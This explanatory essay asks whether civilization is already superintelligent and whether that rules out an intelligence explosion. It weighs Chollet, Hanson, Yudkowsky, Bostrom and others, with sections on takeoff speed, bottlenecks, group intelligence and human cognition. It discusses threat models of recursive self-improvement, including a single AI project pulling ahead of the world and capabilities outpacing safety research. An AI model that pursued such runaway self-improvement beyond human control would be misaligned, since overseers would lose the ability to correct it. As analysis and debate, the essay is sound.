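# Is civilization already superintelligent, and does that rule out an intelligence explosion?

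## What does the argument say, and what is it answering?

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in machine capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and many people who take it seriously picture one machine or project surpassing the rest of humanity within months or even days. Some skeptics reply that intelligence lies in people, tools and institutions working together, rather than in a single machine or project. They argue that this collective can already do far more than any single mind and has improved itself for thousands of years without exploding, so a self-improving AI should progress gradually too. Contributors to this argument include the economists Robin Hanson and Glen Weyl, the AI researcher François Chollet, and the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, though they agree with one another less than this summary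 suggests.

### Good's argument and its terms

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

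In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the argument as a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its predecessor at AI research. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, though. His premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work takes. Suppose the first successor gains ten points on some scale of ability, the next gains five, the one after that two and a half, and so on. The chain never ends, and the total gain never reaches twenty. Or suppose each machine is twice as able as the last but takes thirty years to design and build. Ability would grow exponentially, but too slowly for anyone living through it to call it an explosion. Most of the dispute with the skeptics is about whether better machines would also bring faster progress.

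Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Ord uses the term very broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether an AI edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode or soon taper off. A skeptic can therefore accept recursive self-improvement in this sense and still deny an intelligence explosion, as Chollet does. His examples of self-improving systems include factory robots that make better factory robots, empires that use their conquests to conquer more, and investors whose money makes more money.

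A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive domains. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries.

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) calculates the growth needed for such speeds. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, when it goes to infinity. Growth that becomes infinite at a definite date is called hyperbolic.

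Thorstad also distinguishes two meanings of "growth rate." When a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4, its relative growth is constant because it doubles each time, but its absolute growth accelerates because it adds 1 and then 2. Steady exponential growth is therefore "gradual" to a writer who thinks in percentages and "accelerating" to one who thinks in amounts. Some of the disagreement over civilization's record comes only from this difference in usage.

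A takeoff can also be local or worldwide. In a local explosion, known in slang as "foom", one project with few resources quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's account of the typical scenario, in which a single AI system and its small supporting team find a big innovation in software architecture and then pull ahead. In a worldwide takeoff, the gains spread across many firms and countries. A takeoff of either kind can be fast or slow. For example, a world economy that began to double every month would be a fast worldwide takeoff, while a company that took forty years to overtake everybody else would be a slow local one.

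Ord reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk of letting each AI system do more of the work of building its successor. The practical stakes depend mostly on how fast this loop runs. A fast loop would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to understand and respond, and it would widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind.

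### The skeptics' argument, step by step

The skeptical argument below is closest to the one in Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, though no single text sets it out in quite this form. Each step is paired with the most direct way to deny it.

1. Problem-solving power lies in people, tools and institutions together. *Denial:* chimpanzees also live in groups and environments, so humans must owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to better brains.
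2. This collective already surpasses any individual, and it uses its own products, such as writing, science and computers, to improve itself. *Denial:* a collective that beats every individual at making computer chips may still fall short of the best individuals at many other cognitive tasks, and so fall short of superintelligence.
3. The collective has improved gradually. *Denial:* world economic output has grown exponentially, and over very long periods the growth rate itself has risen.
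4. An advanced AI will be another part of this collective, or a system of the same kind. *Denial:* an AI that thinks much faster than people, copies itself and works its own tools directly might depend little on the collective and behave quite unlike it.
5. AI's self-improvement will therefore be gradual too. *Denial:* even if AI and civilization run the same kind of loop, one may run it thousands of times faster than the other.

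The "or" in the fourth step joins two largely unrelated arguments. If AI is part of civilization, the argument is about bottlenecks, meaning necessary inputs that nobody can speed up as fast as the others. However quickly the AI thinks, it must wait for chips, electricity, experiments and human decisions. If AI is a separate system that resembles civilization, the argument is an analogy, which says that such systems have grown slowly before, so AI will too. Chollet makes the bottleneck argument when he calls software "just one cog in a bigger process". He makes the analogy when he argues that science, possibly the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, advances at a steady pace.

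The analogy and the bottleneck argument depend on different evidence. The analogy fails if civilization has accelerated. The bottleneck argument could still hold in that case, because it concerns which inputs will be scarce in future, and past growth doesn't settle that. But it implies a gradual outcome only if those inputs stay scarce, and an AI might find ways to do without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known advocate of a rapid local explosion, answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Yudkowsky agrees that the world is full of positive feedback loops but denies that this shows how fast a new one would run. In a nuclear weapon, for example, neutrons release more neutrons in a feedback loop that ends long before a bystander can react. He answers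 the bottleneck argument by saying that intelligent agents deliberately work around shortages and often succeed. Otherwise, he argues, the world economy would have stopped growing when some medieval input ran short.

These replies are effective against the claim in Chollet's title that an intelligence explosion is impossible. They do less to show that one is likely, and Yudkowsky says his reply only tests Chollet's arguments and doesn't try to make the whole case for an explosion. An AI's loop could clearly run much faster than civilization's. Whether it would, when it has to include real chips and experiments, is a factual question that we can't answer from the neutron example or the history of science.

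In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the entrepreneur Florent Crivello exposes a different weakness. Crivello likes Chollet's idea that civilization is a kind of external brain, but sees exponential growth in world population and output per person, and concludes that the singularity, another name for the explosion, is already under way. Anyone can reach that view by keeping Chollet's first two steps and reversing the third, so the claim that intelligence is collective does not by itself favour slow progress. At least in the analogy, the case for slow progress depends mostly on the historical premise.

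The explosion hypothesis also does not require a single mind. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the word "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The reply to Chollet likewise argues that it matters little whether the hardware runs a hundred agents or one, provided that the whole pursues goals coherently. A skeptic who shows only that advanced AI will consist of many agents has therefore not addressed how fast its intelligence could grow.

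### Three conclusions from similar premises

Chollet concludes that progress will continue at a roughly linear pace rather than accelerate. He argues that civilization's self-improvement loop has been running for a long time and that AI will enter it much as earlier intelligence-enhancing technologies did.

Hanson accepts that smarter machines may greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy. But he finds it implausible that one small project could keep most of the gain while everyone else, who is also trying to innovate, falls behind.

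In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work together in a Google research team, start from the premise that intelligence is collective and conclude that the next intelligence explosion is "already here". They argue that human intelligence grew in earlier bursts through new forms of social organization, and that AI continues the sequence. They expect this next burst to involve billions of people and even more AI agents.

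These are incompatible as forecasts. If AI made the world economy double every year while dozens of companies stayed roughly level with one another, Chollet would be wrong, Hanson could be right, and Evans and colleagues would have good reason to feel vindicated. If one laboratory instead left all the others behind within a month, that would count against all three.

Of these arguments, only Chollet's denies outright what Good asserted. Good's 1965 argument concerns machines designing machines, and it does not depend on a single project doing all the designing. Hanson's conclusion is therefore compatible with Good's, though it contradicts a stronger claim that Yudkowsky and others added later. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single mind rising alone to superintelligence, but they accept the idea of an intelligence explosion.

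### How the debate developed

Hanson and Yudkowsky began the modern exchange in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened on 12 November by imagining a company, UberTool, whose investors must decide whether to believe that a closed set of tools that improve one another could let it "take over the world". The two debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

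Naam took up the collective argument in 2010. At the end of 2012, Sebastian Benthall told readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expected an intelligence explosion, that organizations were already superhuman intelligences. Naam returned to the argument in February 2014 with two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's website, and Hertling's *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) offered a friendly rebuttal the same month. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), a sympathetic discussion, notes that one of Naam's examples treats the chip-maker Intel as a greater-than-human intelligence.

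Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply followed in late 2017. On 19 November 2025 Weyl gave a talk at Harvard, and the announcement, Harvard Law School's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), names religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. Weyl drew a lesson from this about engineering, not about the speed of takeoff. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he said digital systems become dangerous when their builders separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. Evans and colleagues published their paper in 2026.

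Benthall's post also makes a claim about what organizations pursue, which readers easily confuse with the argument about speed. Benthall warned that some organizations may already be superhuman intelligences with inhuman motives, competing for computing power in ways that threaten people, and that they deserve more worry than a future machine does. Others put it more bluntly, saying that corporations are dangerous because they resemble misaligned AI, that is, AI with goals its makers did not intend. But an oil company might sacrifice the public to its profits whether AI improves slowly or explosively, and knowing that every corporation was benevolent would not help us predict how quickly one AI system could design the next.

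## In what sense is civilization already superintelligent?

Many believers in an intelligence explosion expect it to begin once a greater-than-human intelligence exists. Naam replied in 2010 that such intelligences are already "all around us." He called them distributed intelligences, meaning groups of people who work together with the help of software and vast online stores of knowledge. One of his examples was Intel, which uses computers to design the chips for better computers.

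The writer Magnus Vinding quotes Naam at length in *When Machines Improve Machines* and builds on the idea. Engineers design new machines using programs that do calculations no human could do, and each new machine becomes one of the tools that help to build the next. Vinding argues that superhuman abilities therefore already help to produce further superhuman abilities, and that the result has been continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

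Benthall applied the idea to organizations, counting both their people and their computers as part of them. Such an organization can raise money, buy computing power, hire analysts and pay for AI research. Benthall concluded that many organizations are more intelligent than any human and actively try to become more so. His version is easier to test than Naam's. A company has members, a budget and something like goals, so we can ask how well it does at a given task. It is much harder to say what civilization as a whole is trying to do.

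According to the Harvard Gazette, Weyl said in his Harvard talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because institutions and cultures have capabilities that people lack on their own. One of his examples was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps without having to understand how to make the whole car.

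In the discussion after the talk, Weyl said he judged intelligence more by whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information than by whether it completes a task as a human would. By that standard, a religion that has adapted for two thousand years may be very intelligent even though it could never design a chip. Naam's teams of chip designers also count as very intelligent, but for a different reason.

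No single engineer could design a modern processor, and no single person knows how to make every part of a car. Hardly anyone denies such facts, but people disagree about whether they show intelligence of the kind Good and Bostrom wrote about. If they don't, we may learn little from civilization's history about how fast that kind of intelligence would improve.

### Thinking well and getting things done

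Vinding complains that writers on AI use "intelligence" for two different things. One is cognitive ability, part of which IQ tests try to measure. The other is the ability to achieve goals in general, which also depends on tools, energy and infrastructure. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. People could improve their machines more quickly, but Vinding expects them to run into physical limits, because most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the greatest efficiency that physics allows. From that range, efficiency can double only once or twice more.

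This is convincing about the immediate aftermath but less so about the following decades. People have gained many of their abilities by inventing new kinds of machine, such as the aeroplane, rather than by making what they already had more efficient. They can also build more power stations of the same efficiency. Vinding grants that, but answers that construction needs energy and equipment, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. This is the bottleneck argument, and it doesn't depend on the claim that civilization is superintelligent.

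Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. They observe that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved considerably, and that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. From this variation they infer that if machines overtook humans in techne, they would probably do so over a prolonged period rather than explosively. The reasoning seems to be that the more people differ in ability, the longer machines would take to overtake them all. A machine might outdo someone with hand tools years before it outdid someone with a laboratory and a research budget.

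But how long a machine would take to cross the range of human techne depends on how fast its own techne grows, as well as on how wide the range is. Suppose the best-equipped people have a thousand times the techne of the worst-equipped. A machine whose techne doubled every year would cross that range in about ten years, and one that doubled its techne every week would take about ten weeks. An AI might also start partway up the range, since it can use many of the databases, programs and rented computers that well-equipped people use.

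The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative but still "normal". They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers this distinction central to the disagreement. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think its power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. For example, a program that picked stocks brilliantly would have no effect on the market until somebody let it trade.

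Vinding's complaint about the two meanings of "intelligence" also applies to the skeptics. Their evidence that civilization is superintelligent is largely things like chips, cars and power grids, which show a great ability to achieve goals. But Good's argument is about cognitive ability, particularly the ability to design better machines. If Jebari and Lundborg are right that individual human intelligence has barely changed, the historical record shows what happens when tools, knowledge and institutions improve but brains don't. An AI that redesigned itself would be changing its equivalent of the brain.

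A skeptic can answer that we should measure the intelligence of civilization as a whole rather than of individual brains. Writing, algebra and computers have changed what a person can think about, and the number of researchers has grown enormously. Civilization's cognitive ability has therefore grown a great deal along with its machinery, even without better brains.

### Bostrom's three forms

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide, summarizes the three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in a chapter of *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work they can divide and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

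Corporations come closest to the collective form of superintelligence, according to the introductory website AISafety.info. One company can design every component of a smartphone, and another can run thousands of coffee shops at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did.

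Even so, Bostrom does not count corporations, or humanity as a whole, as a collective superintelligence. He reserves the term for a system that vastly outperforms "any current collective intelligence or other cognitive system" across many very general domains, and he measures this against the early twenty-first century. Present civilization can't qualify, because it would have to vastly outperform itself. Bostrom grants that today's humanity approaches superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.

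Under Bostrom's definitions, a single machine is superintelligent if it greatly exceeds the best human minds, while a group must greatly exceed the entire present world. The higher threshold for groups suits a book about systems that might overpower humanity, but it doesn't explain why civilization hasn't had an intelligence explosion. If some level of ability sets off an explosion, it should do so in any system that reaches it, whether that system has one part or a billion. Either organizations lack the relevant ability or having it isn't enough, and choosing a definition doesn't settle which is true.

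A commenter on Benthall's post gave a different answer. The commenter agreed that organizations have optimization power, the ability to steer events towards outcomes they prefer, but defined intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimization power. By that definition, an intelligent system must do well on many unrelated kinds of problem and must not succeed merely by using enormous resources. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), had also stressed breadth in an earlier conversation that Benthall quoted. He said that some organizations beat the median person at digging oil wells, but that organizations aren't usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems. He added that their members' brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

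Benthall replied that we should judge a system only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company's lack of musical ability doesn't count against it. That sets the bar too low, since a thermostat also has every skill its goal requires. He had a better answer to the point about skull size, which is that many organizations already own or rent warehouses full of computers. A reply to the commenter argued that most of the advantages claimed for AI therefore apply to organizations too.

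The commenter's demand for efficiency also creates a difficulty for people who believe in an intelligence explosion. An AI that needed a whole data center to match one mathematician would do badly by that standard, but it might still be able to design a better AI.

Even without the word "superintelligent", the skeptics can still say that organizations far outperform individuals at designing computers, and that they use the results to design better ones. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, regardless of how well it writes novels. The commenter's definition therefore counts against calling civilization superintelligent but leaves most of the skeptics' argument intact. Muehlhauser's observation that organizations are much better at some tasks than at others is more useful, because it raises the question of which kind of task AI research is.

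### Airliners and board games

Arbital is a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed many of the articles on AI. Its article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that whether a company can far outperform its best individual member depends on whether many people can work on the task in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little more than let its strongest player play, and it would not have beaten the world champion.

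A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why extra workers help so unevenly. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

If nine tenths of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it about 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes the same time however many there are.

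Picking the best member of a larger group also has diminishing returns. Suppose skill at Go follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten people chosen at random will score about 123 on average, the best of a hundred about 138, the best of a thousand about 149 and the best of a million about 173. Going from a thousand people to a million adds only 24 points.

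Arbital's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played a "World Team" over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He later said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The result supports Arbital's claim that a crowd does not play far above the best individual. Kasparov's remark about the effort is evidence for the skeptics, because the typical member of such a crowd would have been no challenge for him. Discussion and voting evidently raised the World Team far above its average member, close to the level of the best player alive.

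It was also only one game, under one crude method of combining opinions, and in later games the single player has sometimes won and sometimes only drawn. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew against a crowd of 143,000 at Freestyle Chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Chess.com). The game began on 4 April and lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* (Paul) lists some of the earlier contests.

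| Year | Single player | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | more than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | users of a Norwegian news site | draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | players from Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | about 70,000 people | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | more than 143,000 people | draw |

The crowd won none of these five games, though they aren't a complete record of such contests. Voting can also be fragile. On the fifth move of the 2025 game, 35 percent of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and it fell only about 700 votes short. Dane Mattson, one of the crowd's five coaches, said that its discussions became more organized as the game went on. The headline number also overstates the amount of thinking, because the players cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about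 16,000 a move.

None of these games tested the kind of collective that Naam described, which includes software. In 1997, two years before he beat the World Team, Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, a computer built by a team at IBM. The engineers succeeded because they could divide up the work of building a chess computer, as they could if they were designing an airliner. They couldn't have beaten Kasparov by voting on moves. Google DeepMind did the same for Go in 2016, a few years after the date of Arbital's Go example, so that example no longer holds.

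Naam can take this as evidence that a collective can get around its weakness at a task by building a tool. A proponent of an explosion can reply that the superhuman play came from the machine, and that a machine with general abilities could bring the same jump in many fields at once.

Experiments on small groups show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several, and in most of them groups outperformed individuals. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone, partly because members caught one another's mistakes. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups did better at solving crosswords but not at making them. Taylor and Faust (1952) used puzzles like twenty questions and found that groups of four did no better than groups of two. AI Impacts concludes that groups often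 beat individuals of similar average intelligence, but the superintelligence claim requires them to beat the best individual.

AI research includes both kinds of work. A laboratory can divide thousands of experiments among its staff, but choosing a promising direction may depend on a few people's judgment, and each result affects what is worth trying next. Large laboratories are already superhuman at AI research to the extent that progress comes from the divisible work, and AI workers would increase their capacity for it. Where progress depends on judgment, laboratories perform about as well as their best people, so an AI with better judgment than any person would add an ability that no laboratory has now.

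### What AI has that groups of people lack

Speed is the clearest difference. A company can do more thinking than one person, but it can't have a single chain of thoughts faster than its members can. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee can react as fast as any other human, but the company itself contributes only the procedures it worked out months or years before. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would.

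Bostrom points out that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, but an AI's thinking speed can't be read off that figure, since one step of its reasoning can take an enormous number of component operations. The figures for thinking speed are far lower in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 chapter of Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He suggested that developers could raise automated researchers from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by running fewer copies, though still a million of them. A year's human thinking takes about ten weeks at the lower speed and less than four days at the higher one.

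Amdahl's law limits this advantage as well. If a tenth of a research project's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. Human groups face a different limit because, unlike faster thinking, hiring more people doesn't shorten the steps of reasoning that must happen in order.

AI can also be copied quickly. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, but a trained AI can run on another computer as soon as someone has transferred the files. The copy has everything the original learned, including skills that no one has managed to write down. But copies need chips to run on, and they all have the same blind spots. AI Impacts explains that the average of many people's estimates is usually more accurate than one person's because their random errors cancel out. Averaging the answers of identical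 copies doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

People also communicate slowly. An engineer who understands a problem has to put that understanding into words, and a colleague has to rebuild it from them. Arbital suggests that an AI could instead enlarge a single mind and solve problems that need "one BIG brain". In *How group minds differ*, Hanson, who is skeptical of a local explosion, calls groups the superintelligences "that we already have", but thinks that formal organizations put few resources into abstract thought. They can consider an argument or admit a mistake mainly through the few people at the top, who often don't hear bad news from below.

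Arbital also expects an AI's copies to cooperate perfectly, while employees have careers and families to think about. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prison. Copies of one AI would start with the same dispositions, but that doesn't guarantee a common purpose. If two rival firms each told a copy to win the same contract, the copies would compete. That leaves open whether large societies of AI agents would coordinate better than people do.

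The last advantage is access to one's own algorithms. Since an AI is software, it or its developers can change any part of it and test the result. A company can reorganize its departments, but it can't change how its employees' brains work. Arbital says that corporations rarely even try to improve how they think. For example, it says few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

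This contrast is sharper for corporations than for civilization. Vinding notes that even the largest company is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on the rest. Over the centuries, civilization has changed how it thinks in ways that no one firm could, for example by adopting statistics and controlled experiments. And although developers can freely edit the billions of numbers in a modern AI model, they understand only a little of what those numbers do, so they may not know what to change. Being able to edit a system helps most with the parts that people understand, such as the training code.

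Arbital adds a stricter test, efficiency: a system is efficient relative to you if you can't spot its mistakes in advance. An ordinary chess player who sees a strong program make a strange move should assume that the move is good. Nobody should assume the same about a corporation's strategy, because outsiders often see a better one. A commenter on the AI Impacts page concludes from this that corporations are not superintelligences. Someone replied that efficiency is relative, and that a company might make mistakes that a market would catch and still be far more capable than any one person. The reply is right that such mistakes don't rule out calling a corporation superintelligent, but the original comment shows that a corporation's strength in engineering doesn't extend to all its decisions.

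### "Precedented, therefore harmless"

Even if a corporation like Boeing and a machine superintelligence both count as superintelligent, it doesn't follow that the machine will be as manageable as Boeing. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* calls this kind of inference "precedented, therefore harmless". Its example is someone who says that supernovas can't be a serious problem because we already have thermonuclear weapons, which also release "super" amounts of heat, and society has managed to regulate them. Putting bombs and supernovas in the same category doesn't show that the same precautions will work for both.

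*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. It interprets them as arguing that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies, and is therefore normal. It replies that the effects may be gradual, but only at first.

Skeptics have several answers. Naam and Chollet use civilization as evidence about speed, and a slow process can still do great harm, so "harmless" misdescribes their conclusion. The charge is also too easy to make, because every argument from experience puts a new case in a category with old ones. An engineer does this when arguing that a new bridge will stand because similar bridges have stood. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asks whether the supposed fallacy is a new kind of straw man, since the page quotes nobody who commits it.

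The bridge case differs from the supernova case because the engineer knows why the old bridges stood and can check that the new one shares those features. A skeptic can try to do the same for civilization by identifying what kept its progress gradual. If progress was gradual because factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, an AI that needs both faces the same delay, however many copies it has. But if the limits were the speed of human thought and the decades it takes to train each new expert, the precedent doesn't apply to AI, because AI changes both.

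## Does human power come from individual brains or from shared culture?

Chollet thinks a brain achieves very little on its own. In the essay that Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago. That person would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges, but might become a physicist if born today. Chollet concludes that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, now limit what they can do. He expects an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a clever person does.

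If Chollet is right, improving an AI's equivalent of a brain would gain little unless its surroundings improved too. He supports his view with a mathematical theorem, the lives of people with very high IQs, and cases of children who grew up without human company.

### A theorem about all possible worlds

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Chollet infers that general intelligence does not exist, and that each species' intelligence is specialized for its own way of life. He doubts that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days.

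The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and thinks we can't infer anything useful from it about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky explains why with a coin. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, nobody can learn anything from past flips about the next one. Even after a thousand heads in a row, as many sequences continue with heads as with tails, so you should still give heads a 50 percent chance.

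Now suppose that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that at the start you consider every bias equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A specialist who knows in advance that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time will predict better at first, but someone using Laplace's rule catches up within a couple of hundred flips. The rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, where the specialist would never correct the 73 percent estimate. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon predicts every flip, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads.

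So in any world with regularities, such as ours, some learners are more general than others. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience of its particular situation, but this might be three days' worth rather than three decades'. People could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, since they have learned to fly aeroplanes. The coin example shows that the theorem doesn't imply a low limit on general ability, though it doesn't establish how high the limit is.

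### Geniuses and feral children

Chollet also argues that if individual brains were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They are good examples of people who solved such problems, but none of them took over the world.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people vary too little to tell us much about other possible minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. It also couldn't have contained a complicated faculty that other people lack, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If such a faculty needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly. Complicated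 faculties therefore evolve only when almost everybody has almost all the parts. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model with slightly different engine sizes.

Human geniuses are therefore poor evidence about an AI with a very different design. They are better evidence about the start of an intelligence explosion, when the AI might be only slightly more able than the best researchers. At that stage, its advantage would have to come from speed and numbers, unless a little extra ability makes a large difference in AI research.

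In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet restates the point by calling intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. Whether this is reassuring depends on how close humans already are to the limit. Yudkowsky thinks they are still far from it, and he mentions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Chollet could reply that this matters little when people have calculators.

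Chollet says feral children never acquire language or other human behaviour, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* uses such cases to question whether humans are much smarter than other animals. Yudkowsky compares feral children to a child who never sees light, in whom the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly. Light doesn't supply the machinery for seeing, but the brain could rely on it because it was always there during our evolution, as were other people. The cases show that a human brain needs company to develop, but not how much of the finished mind comes from that company. They are also poor experiments, because such children have usually suffered severe neglect.

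### Toddlers and apes

Yudkowsky likes to test skeptical arguments by applying them to chimpanzees. Like humans, chimpanzees are limited by their bodies, companions and surroundings, and even the cleverest has never built a rocket. Applying Chollet's reasoning about human geniuses to chimpanzees would lead to the conclusion that no human could walk on the Moon. So a skeptic who thinks larger and better brains count for little has to explain where the human advantage came from.

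One explanation is that humans became unusually good at learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved following someone's gaze, understanding gestures and copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outscored the apes on both kinds of task.

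| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire the rest of human thinking. This conclusion fits the skeptics' view well. The apes had some exposure to human culture because they had grown up in close contact with human carers, but they could take in little of it.

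The tie is less impressive than it looks, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers with most of their mental development ahead of them. Some of that development comes from schooling and some from brain growth, and a test of toddlers can't separate the two. The children also beat the chimpanzees at three of the four tasks about cause and effect. For example, when they had to work out from a noise where a reward was hidden, the children were right 85 percent of the time and the chimpanzees 61 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human skill may be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would also be useful in engineering.

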